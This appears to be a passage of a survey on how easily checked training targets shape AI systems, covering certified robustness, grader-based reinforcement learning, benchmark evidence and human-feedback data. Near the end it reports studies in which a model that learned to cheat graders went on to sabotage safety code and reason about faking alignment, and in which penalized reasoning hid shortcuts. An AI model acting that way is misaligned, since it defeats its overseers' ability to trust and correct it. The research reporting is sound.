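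They attribute this to two other properties of a bound that affect training. One is *continuity*, meaning that a tiny change in the weights changes the bound only slightly. CROWN's bound lacks continuity because CROWN chooses between two lower bounds for each unstable neuron. For example, let the output be ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and w a trainable weight close to zero. The true minimum is 1. If w is zero or slightly negative, CROWN uses the fact that a ReLU is never below 0 and gets the right answer. If w is slightly positive, it uses the fact that a ReLU is never below its input, and the lower bound drops to w, which is almost 0. Training follows the local slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect this drop.

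The other property is *sensitivity*, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights in a fixed direction and worked out what curve the bound follows. For IBP, the curve consists of straight pieces. For CROWN, it can be a ratio of polynomials, and for a network with three weight layers of 100 neurons each, they put the upper limit on the polynomials' degree at 60,000. Such a curve can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

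Their Theorem 1 shows that if one relaxation is provably tighter than another on every network, the best network for the tighter one has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network for the looser one, because the tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one does. One of the five relaxations, hBox, is provably tighter than IBP, yet training with it gave a certified accuracy of 83.7%. The network trained with IBP would have scored at least 86.8% under hBox, so hBox training missed a better network. The theorem does not apply to CROWN, which tends to be tighter in practice but is not provably so.

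So researchers prefer IBP because training can optimize its bounds effectively, even though those bounds are loose on networks that weren't trained for it. Ease of checking includes both how little compute a checker needs and how smoothly its score responds to changes in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues tried systematic modifications to the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often damaged another, and no modified version outperformed IBP. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found exceptions to the paradox, with tighter relaxations training better networks when ε was small or when changes to the image were measured differently.

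### The cost in accuracy

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with each of the main methods and tuned each method's settings. The results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 are below. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly under strong attacks.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
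|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27% | not reported | not reported |
| PGD (adversarial) | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| EDAC (adversarial) | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

"About 0%" means that the verifier could not prove any of the first ten test images robust within 1,000 seconds each, not that adversarially trained networks fail on almost every image. Trying all 10,000 images could have taken almost four months on one machine. Ten images are a small sample. Even if the verifier could prove a quarter of all images robust in time, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time.

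The true robust accuracy of the EDAC network (trained with a refinement of PGD) could therefore be anywhere up to 42.48%, while that of the MTL-IBP network lies between 35.41% and 36.02%. Certified training produces this narrow range, but it lowers natural accuracy by about 25 percentage points compared with EDAC and 37 points compared with standard training. That loss may be acceptable to a user who needs to know that an attack will fail on a given image, since an unproved network can't guarantee this. The certified network would hardly suit someone sorting holiday photographs, because it would mislabel almost half of them.

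Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained one network adversarially, then used it as the teacher for a second network of the same design, whose training combined the teacher's answers with the IBP loss. At 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% natural accuracy, 41.99% accuracy under attack and about 0% certified accuracy. The student had 53.69%, 36.69% and 35.84% respectively. Even with a good teacher and a network of the same size, the student was almost 20 points less accurate on unmodified images when its training included a bound.

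These figures fit the idea of crowding out, but the loss of natural accuracy varies a great deal. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP has a natural accuracy of 99.18%, compared with 99.50% for standard training, and a certified accuracy of 98.37%. The loss has also shrunk on some harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, at 1/255, plain IBP has a natural accuracy of 26.77% and a certified accuracy of 19.82%, while the method of Melis and colleagues reaches 40.06% and 28.19%. Standard training has a natural accuracy of 47.96%. Better methods raised both numbers, so much of the earlier loss came from crude training and wasn't needed to make networks provable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 35.28% with plain IBP to 35.84%.

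Melis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gradually reduced the weight on the bound. On TinyImageNet, natural and certified accuracy rose together at first, but beyond a certain point natural accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell sharply. In the multitask model's terms, the two goals are complements over part of the range and substitutes over the rest. A developer who maximizes only certified accuracy stops reducing the weight where the two goals begin to conflict.

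Another option is to change the type of network. SortNet replaces ReLU neurons with a design whose output can never change faster than its input, which makes bounds much easier to obtain. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reaches 40.39% certified and 54.84% natural accuracy, both higher than the ReLU student's. At 2/255, both are lower than the student's, with natural accuracy at 67.72% compared with 79.21%.

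### Tuning to the certified number

Every training method has settings, such as α in MTL-IBP, that trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues chose the settings in their benchmark to maximize certified accuracy, "with natural accuracy improvements seen as a bonus". They did not use natural accuracy to select which version of a network to report, even though it is easy to measure and every paper reports it.

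Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tested how much this choice matters. For each method, they looked for a *Pareto front*, the set of results on which neither kind of accuracy can rise without the other falling. They used an automatic search that tried 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark, choosing new combinations based on earlier results.

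For plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the benchmark had reported a natural accuracy of 48.51% and a certified accuracy of 35.28%. Kaulen and colleagues found settings that raised natural accuracy by about four points, to 52.59%, and lowered certified accuracy by only 0.19 points, to 35.09%. Tuning for certified accuracy had hidden this option and made IBP look almost six points worse than MTL-IBP on unmodified images.

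The comparison had been further off at 2/255. CROWN-IBP, which uses CROWN for the last layer and IBP for the others, went from 67.60% natural and 57.11% certified accuracy to 76.33% and 60.94%. It had trailed SABR in the benchmark by about 10 points of natural and 6.5 points of certified accuracy, and it now trails one of the new SABR results by less than four points on each. Part of the gain may come from a different implementation of CROWN-IBP, since Kaulen and colleagues left out a shortcut that saves computation. But both numbers rose, so the old settings were also badly tuned. The methods differ less on the new fronts than the literature had suggested, and at 8/255 all four methods they compared contribute to the combined front.

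Their results weaken the case that certification itself causes all of the accuracy loss, but most of the loss remains. None of the settings they list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reaches 57% natural accuracy. Their search also excluded networks with less than 25% certified accuracy, so it does not show how much certified accuracy a network can have while matching the natural accuracy of an adversarially trained one.

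Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results, so those images are no longer held out. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a separate fifth of the training images instead, every method did worse at 2/255. Setting those images aside may have left less data for training, which would also lower the results, but they conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well the methods work on new images.

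### Robustness that proofs fail to improve

Certified training can leave a network less resistant to attacks than adversarial training does, even though that resistance is what the proof is about. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attacked networks trained with four certified methods and with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained networks usually resisted better. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the error rate under attack was 50.6% for the adversarially trained network and 58.5% for the best certified one. On unmodified images, the error rates were about 19% and 45%.

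At 8/255, however, the best certified methods did slightly better under attack than adversarial training, and on MNIST they did much better at large radii. With ε = 0.4, attacks caused errors on 32.1% of images for the adversarially trained network and 10.4% for the best certified one. The comparison also favors adversarial training, because attacks can miss images that would cause errors. The verifier limits how many such images there can be for networks with proofs, but the number is unknown for the others.

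De Bartolomeis and colleagues link the gap to unstable neurons, for which relaxations are much looser. Networks had more unstable neurons during training, and a wider gap, when the radius was larger and, in experiments on artificial data, when points of different classes lay closer together. The researchers could not change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed, so this correlation does not prove that unstable neurons cause the gap.

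The later certified training methods in Mao and colleagues' benchmark have narrowed the gap with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP and plain PGD training are about equally accurate under attack, although EDAC is more than six points ahead. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reaches 67.69% under attack, while both adversarial methods reach about 72.4%. Networks trained to be provable are still somewhat less robust than those from the best adversarial training, as far as attacks can measure.

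### What a robustness certificate covers

A certificate guarantees the right label for every image in one box, including every smaller box around the same image. A proof at 8/255 gives no guarantee at 9/255, or for every change within a limit on the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value. A box of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5 each allow changes that the other excludes. The L2 limit allows a single color value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the box allows, while the box allows all 3,072 values to change by 8/255 at once, an L2 change of about 1.74.

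Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured how well training for certificates in one norm carries over to another. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for L∞ certificates at 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 6.0% for L2 changes of up to 0.5. A network trained for L2 certificates had a certified accuracy of 0% for L∞ changes. These figures count only what the verifier could prove, so the networks may resist more changes. Still, a user who relied on the certificate would have almost no guarantee if an attacker switched to the other norm.

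Certificates also apply only to particular images. A certified accuracy of 35.41% means that proofs exist for that share of the test images. A user could run the verifier on a new photograph and perhaps prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the box, but not that the answer is right, because nobody has labeled the photograph. The share of certifiable images may also change if new photographs come from a different source. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, warns that talk of guarantees can create a false sense of security, since attackers need not stay within the bounds that a proof assumes.

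Even inside the box, the guaranteed label can be wrong. Training assumes that the right label is the same throughout the box, but a large box can contain images that people would label differently. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a way to generate such images for MNIST by changing a digit within the allowed limit until human judges see a different one. Certified networks kept the original label and so disagreed with people. Networks trained for robustness were more vulnerable to these images than ordinary ones, and the paper concludes that optimizing for robustness in the box "actively harms" performance on them. A constant label is a proxy for a correct one, and for these images the proof guarantees an incorrect label. The problem arises only when the box is large compared with the differences between classes, so it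 is a reason to choose ε carefully and not an objection to every certificate.

### Effects outside the box

Certified training also has side effects that may be useful. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks had sparser activations, meaning fewer neurons were active for a given image. They also had fewer unstable neurons, which makes the network's response to small changes smoother. Some researchers deliberately train sparse language models because they are easier to interpret.

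Fewer active neurons can go with either a better network or a worse one, so sparsity may reflect wasted capacity in some cases but not in others. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than plain IBP and had higher natural and certified accuracy. With ε = 0.3, the better methods kept more neurons active. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, none of the certified methods did so, and these networks also lost the most natural accuracy.

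In a more direct test, Mao and colleagues measured how much of its natural accuracy each network kept on a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption that did not occur in training. Certified networks kept more than ordinary ones on every corruption except changes in brightness. They did better than adversarially trained networks on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with stripes. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified training helped with local faults such as blur, noise and pixelation, but certified networks did worse than ordinary ones when brightness or contrast changed across the whole image. A small ε-box contains some blurred and noisy images but none that are much brighter everywhere, so the gains were mostly on changes that resemble those in training.

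Comparing networks by the share of their accuracy they keep on corrupted images is fair on MNIST, where they all start with a natural accuracy of around 99%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this measure would make certified training look better than it is. Even if the MTL-IBP network kept all of its 54.28% natural accuracy, a standard network would only need to keep 60% of its own to label more corrupted photographs correctly.

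Jiang and colleagues found another spillover when they trained networks for L∞ and L2 certificates together. The networks also gained certified robustness to rotations, changes of scale and altered patches, none of which was a training target. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, by contrast, networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably perform better on corrupted images. A developer who wants to know which of two certified networks handles such images better would therefore have to test both on them.

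## Training on tasks that a program can grade

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check a model's answers one at a time, rather than checking a property of the network itself as certified training does. RLVR requires no proof about the model, so developers can use it on very large language models, but each grade covers only what the program checks.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first have to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces this learned model with a program, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer.

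### How a grade changes the weights

UI-Mate is a model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Its developers, the Tencent Hy Frontier Team (2026), first trained it to imitate successful recordings and then used RLVR. For each task, the current model makes several attempts, each on its own copy of the same virtual computer. When an attempt ends, a program inspects the computer's state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each grade to get the attempt's *advantage*. It then changes the weights to make responses from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and responses from the others less likely.

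Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing, so the Tencent team drops it. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

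Eight attempts have a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure if the model solves the task half the time, and an 8% chance if it solves the task 1% of the time. With RLVR, the model therefore learns mostly from tasks it can already solve occasionally. This is a second selection effect, in addition to the one from needing a grader.

An attempt at a computer task can take dozens of turns, and failed attempts are often longer because they involve more trial and error. If the two successes took 10 turns each and the six failures took 20 each, using the plain average would give the 20 successful turns a total advantage of 15 and the 120 failed turns a total of −30. The Tencent team instead weights the average by the number of turns, which makes it 20/140, or about 0.14, so the two totals cancel.

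Every turn in an attempt still gets the same advantage, including turns that didn't affect the outcome. If a habit makes no difference to success, it should be about as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel over many groups. But a habit that helps the model succeed becomes more common whether or not the user would approve of it. For example, a model with a limited number of turns might learn to dismiss warnings without reading them if the grader only looks at the finished file. The Tencent team can add a teacher model that marks which turns made progress or caused an error. This changes how credit is divided between turns, but the final grade doesn't change.

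### What a task needs before it can enter training

The Tencent team admits a task to RLVR only if its grader R satisfies

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1,

where E₀ is the starting state of the computer and E* is a reference end state in which the task is complete. The first equation rules out graders that reward the model for doing nothing, and the second rules out graders that no correct solution can satisfy.

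A grader can return 0 at the start of a task and 1 on the reference solution and still be bad. Suppose the task is to export the March sales chart as a PDF. A grader that only checks whether a PDF exists would meet both requirements, but it would also return 1 for a blank page. The team therefore checks that each grader rejects a plausible wrong result, such as the February chart, and accepts a correct result that differs from the reference, such as the March chart exported from another application. A separate agent writes the grader from the task description, without seeing how the reference solution was produced. The team then uses the model's real attempts to find further faults, and repairs them before admitting the task.

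These requirements exclude several kinds of work, including cases where the right response is to change nothing because the request is harmful or impossible. A grader that checks only the computer's state would then have to return 1 for the starting state, which the first equation rules out. Developers could ask the model to leave a message explaining why it declined, but the grader would need to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

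The second equation excludes tasks for which nobody can construct a finished example. RLVR in general does not always require one, since a proof checker can grade attempts at a theorem that nobody has proved. But some tasks have neither a reference solution nor a procedure that would recognize one. Liu and colleagues list safety, politeness, tone and creativity among the properties that are hard to specify through a single correct response. Other results come too late to be useful as a grade, such as whether a sales presentation brings in customers during the following year. A grader that inspects only the end state also misses much of what happened along the way. An agent that read private messages while looking for a file could leave the computer in the same state as one that did not.

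The Tencent team notes that data production also favors tasks that are inexpensive to set up, so short tasks in a single application accumulate while long workflows, transfers between applications and recovery from mistakes remain rare. To counteract this, the team sorts tasks by the abilities they require and generates more where coverage is thin. It also controls for task length and adds recordings of people doing real work. On a benchmark of 100 long office tasks, the finished model succeeded on 41.0%, compared with 23.3% for the model it started from. Rebalancing can evidently correct some of the selection, but only among tasks that a program can grade, and programs also graded this benchmark.

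### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed a general rule about which tasks AI will learn. His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

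- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

How easily a task can be checked depends partly on preparation. Reading code to see whether it works is slow, but once someone has written thorough tests, checking another solution takes almost no effort. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition. Wei also describes tasks that are harder to check than to produce. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

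A plausible mechanism for the law is that fast and accurate checks let a network take many training steps, each with a reliable signal. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. People want the solution itself to a problem like this, so it does not matter whether the system's ability extends to anything else. It does matter in safety training, where nobody needs another correct answer to an exercise and the purpose is to change how the model behaves elsewhere.

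Wei's evidence is less convincing. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to verify, so they provide little evidence of how fast AI improves on such tasks. His claim that AI will solve every verifiable task that is "possible to solve" is hard to refute, since a defender can always say that an unsolved task was impossible or needs more time.

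The law makes one testable prediction. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. Testing this requires measuring performance on tasks that are hard to score.

### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

The evaluation organization METR measures AI progress in *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, added tasks that take people far longer. It found that some capabilities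 were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

Newsroom America describes two of the tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results fit the pattern Wei predicted.

But models also improved on the harder-to-score work. METR rated evaluation designs by models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would find useful in their own work. Some of this improvement may have carried over from training on checkable tasks, but it may also come from human feedback, better data or larger models. The ratings do not separate these causes.

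It is also hard to tell which kind of ability is improving faster, because a doubling of task length every four months and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" are on different scales. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish. Ease of checking therefore affects what people know about AI progress as well as the progress itself, since a large gain in judgment would be harder to document than a large gain in coding.

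Another problem with comparing the two kinds of task is that they differ in more than ease of checking. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier and more verifiable. That comparison alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from verifiability.

Some figures in the same OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), fit the law less neatly. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Such software should be relatively easy to test for correct output and speed, whereas deciding whether a training run is going well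 takes some judgment. If only verifiability mattered, one would expect the agents to do better on the software, but monitoring may be the easier job.

OpenAI's agents also improved quickly on the work its researchers delegated to them. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI did not divide these tasks by how easy they were to check.

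Overall, the evidence supports a weaker version of Wei's law. Easy checking helps a great deal, and models are currently better at tasks that are easy to check, but they also improve at tasks that no program can grade. It is still unclear how much of that improvement comes from RLVR.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Software allows a closer comparison, because a program and a person can judge the same piece of work. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes become part of the code. They want a change to work, but also to be readable, documented and easy to build on.

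METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) examined 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, passed the developers' own tests on 38% of the tasks. When METR reviewed the code by hand, none of it was ready to merge. Common faults included poor test coverage, missing documentation and violations of the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task would take. So the agent's work was often useful, but the tests overstated how much of the job it had finished.

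In 2026, METR followed this with a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects, graded by tests. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being bound by the test results. Because maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, METR also had them review human-written changes that their projects had merged. They accepted 68% of those, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

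The agents couldn't respond to criticism, as a human contributor normally would, so some rejected solutions might have needed only a small revision. The comparison also doesn't show that training on tests made the code worse. A model might have written equally untidy code before RLVR and only become better at making it work. To tell whether training made the code worse or just failed to improve it, researchers would have to show maintainers code from the same model before and after training, ideally on problems that both versions solved.

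### Guessing, confidence and instructions

Some side effects of RLVR are easier to measure than the quality of code. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss several, which they call the "RLVR tax". They argue that RLVR works, but that reports of its gains often leave out losses in reliability.

One such loss follows from grading answers 0 or 1. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model that guesses correctly with probability p scores p on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know." Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven decline to answer and one guesses correctly. The guess has an advantage of 0.875 and the refusals have one of −0.125, so training makes the model more likely to guess. If a wrong answer scored −c instead, guessing would raise the expected score only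 when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model would need more than a 50% chance of being right, and with c = 3, more than 75%.

Tu and colleagues tested three families of models on factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered and compared the accuracy of models at the same scale, using only the questions that all of those models had attempted. They also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 80% confident and right 30% of the time has an error of 0.5.

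| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary version | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on written reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B model with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary version | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on written reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B model with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
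| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The number of questions differed between families, so the counts are comparable only within each family. All three families became much more willing to answer. In the 14B and 32B families, however, models that had only learned to imitate written reasoning already showed almost the entire drop in unanswered questions, as well as the rise in calibration error. The versions with reinforcement learning had slightly lower calibration error than these imitation-only models. The imitated reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so RLVR may have contributed indirectly. But these figures do not show that the grading step itself made the smaller models overconfident.

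Accuracy and calibration both improved from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error. That would put V3 at about 77% confidence with 27.5% accuracy, and R1 at about 66% with 34.6%. R1 is still far too confident, but less so than V3. But R1 also attempted about 400 questions that V3 had left unanswered, and its accuracy on those was only modest. Whether users are better off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for them than no answer.

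For instruction following, Tu and colleagues rely on other people's experiments, which had mixed results. In several, models trained for long reasoning became worse at keeping to a required format or other constraints. Another experiment tested models on IFBench, a set of 58 constraints that do not occur in training. Models tended to overfit to the few constraints they had practiced, but RLVR on precise instructions also improved their performance on new ones. The effect of training on instruction following thus depends partly on whether the grader checks it. Tu and colleagues recommend either including instructions in the reward or testing them separately. They also cite evidence that longer written reasoning gives attackers more material to exploit and can reveal private information, but they did not measure these effects themselves.

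Some apparent gains come from the way researchers measure them. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight, since 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83. If a trained model gets eight attempts and the original model gets one, the trained model can therefore score much higher even when the two are equally able. Tu and colleagues reran published models under matched conditions. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, their results differed from the reported scores by 7.87 points for one model and 6.14 for another. Models may also have seen benchmark questions during earlier training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory.

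These corrections matter for how RLVR affects performance on ungraded tasks. If it mainly makes a model more likely to give on the first attempt an answer it could already find in many attempts, there may be little new ability to carry over. Some of the studies Tu and colleagues review support this view, because the original models catch up when both models get the same large number of attempts. Others find that longer training with suitable rewards produces solutions that repeated sampling from the original model does not reach. The benefits also extend further in mathematics, programming and science than in less familiar areas such as logic puzzles and tables, where models improved when trained on those areas directly. All of these areas have graders, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about tasks without them.

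### When learning to cheat changes other behavior

The tests in METR's comparisons missed faults that nobody had asked the model to avoid. Training with a flawed grader can also change a model's behavior well beyond the graded tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied how learning to cheat on programming tasks affects the rest of a model's behavior.

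The researchers began with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. They gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through additional training documents or in its instructions. They then chose real programming environments from Anthropic's training because their graders could be cheated. When they trained the model on these environments with reinforcement learning, it learned to cheat, as expected.

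At about the point where the model learned to cheat the programming graders, its scores also got worse on tests of behavior that those graders never examined. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. It also cooperated with fictional malicious users, though none of these behaviors earned any reward during training.

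This result is better described as harmful spillover, because it does not fit the multitask model's account of crowding out. Sabotage does not free any computation for writing code, and the training gave the AI model no reason to put less effort into honesty. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that the AI model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad behavior, so training it to cheat also made it more likely to act like the kind of character who cheats.

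Anthropic tested this explanation with a remedy it calls *inoculation prompting*. During training, it told the model in its instructions that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards and the cheating were the same, so the spread from cheating to other misbehavior must have depended on what cheating meant in context. Inoculation prompting limits that spread but leaves the developer with a model that cheats on its programming tasks, so it does not replace a better grader.

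Preventing the cheating also worked, as did safety training on a wide range of situations. Ordinary RLHF with chat-like prompts only partly fixed the problem. The model then behaved well in conversations like those in its training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was gone.

The experiment shows that cheating can spread to ungraded behavior, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers gave the model information about how to cheat and chose environments where cheating would succeed. A developer with sound graders might see little of the effect. But both conditions could plausibly arise in ordinary training, because models now learn about cheating from public text, and large collections of automatically generated tasks are likely to include some faulty graders.

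The reasoning a model writes before it answers may help developers catch such problems, but only as long as training does not optimize that reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

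## Human feedback on tasks that raters find easy to judge

Programs can't grade tact, or whether an explanation suits the person who asked, so developers also train language models on human judgments. With RLHF, which takes its reward from a model of people's preferences, developers can check almost any kind of response, but only for the qualities that raters notice.

### From comparisons to a reward

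*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the responses, so the roughly 31,000 prompts needed no human labels.

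Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, a rater prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When two responses have equal rewards, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the probability that the rater prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, since adding 10 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore show which response people prefer, and how reliably, but not whether either is good enough.

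In the last stage, the training algorithm maximizes the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's responses have moved from those of the model it started from. Without this penalty, the model could drift toward strange responses that exploit errors in the reward model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

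### Which prompts, raters and comparisons remain

Ease of judging affects which data are collected, before any training. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public Nvidia dataset of 10,681 prompts, each with two rated responses. Nvidia removed prompts that contained code, because the raters lacked programming expertise, and prompts in languages other than English. A reward model trained on this data will still score a computer program or a letter in French, but the data contain hardly any ratings of either. The InstructGPT labelers had instructions to skip any prompt where the task was very unclear.

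Developers also screen raters for agreement. OpenAI tested candidates on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and Nvidia's contractor removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Such rules catch careless raters, but they can also make someone who checks facts more thoroughly than everyone else look unreliable. OpenAI's screening apparently did little for consistency. The labelers who passed it agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group that had not taken the test.

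Developers then remove comparisons on which raters disagree. Nvidia collected up to five ratings of each HelpSteer2 response, kept the three that agreed most, and then dropped about 10% of the samples because those ratings still differed too much. Over the whole project, Nvidia and its contractor excluded about half of all ratings. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 at the start to 0.71 after clearer guidelines and quality checks, and to 0.79 after the final filtering. The last increase came from removing samples, so it doesn't show how well people had judged the ones that remained.

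In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed a similar procedure for a larger dataset. They excluded samples with large disagreements because the task may have been too subjective or some raters may have "missed important aspects". In the second case, the filter removes examples in which one person noticed something that others overlooked. The team also left ties out of reward-model training. *Omni-Reward* (2025) similarly removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree and another 23% because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific.

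Some questions are too hard for raters to judge. OpenAI first asked its labelers whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. It asked instead about features visible in the text, such as sexual or violent content and insults to protected groups. A polite answer that helps someone commit fraud has none of these features.

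Developers can reverse part of this selection by paying for specialist raters. HelpSteer3-Preference includes code, science and 13 languages besides English because Nvidia paid for raters with relevant degrees, software engineering experience or fluency in the language. But even specialists have limited time for each response and can overlook a flaw.

### The reward for removing a hidden flaw

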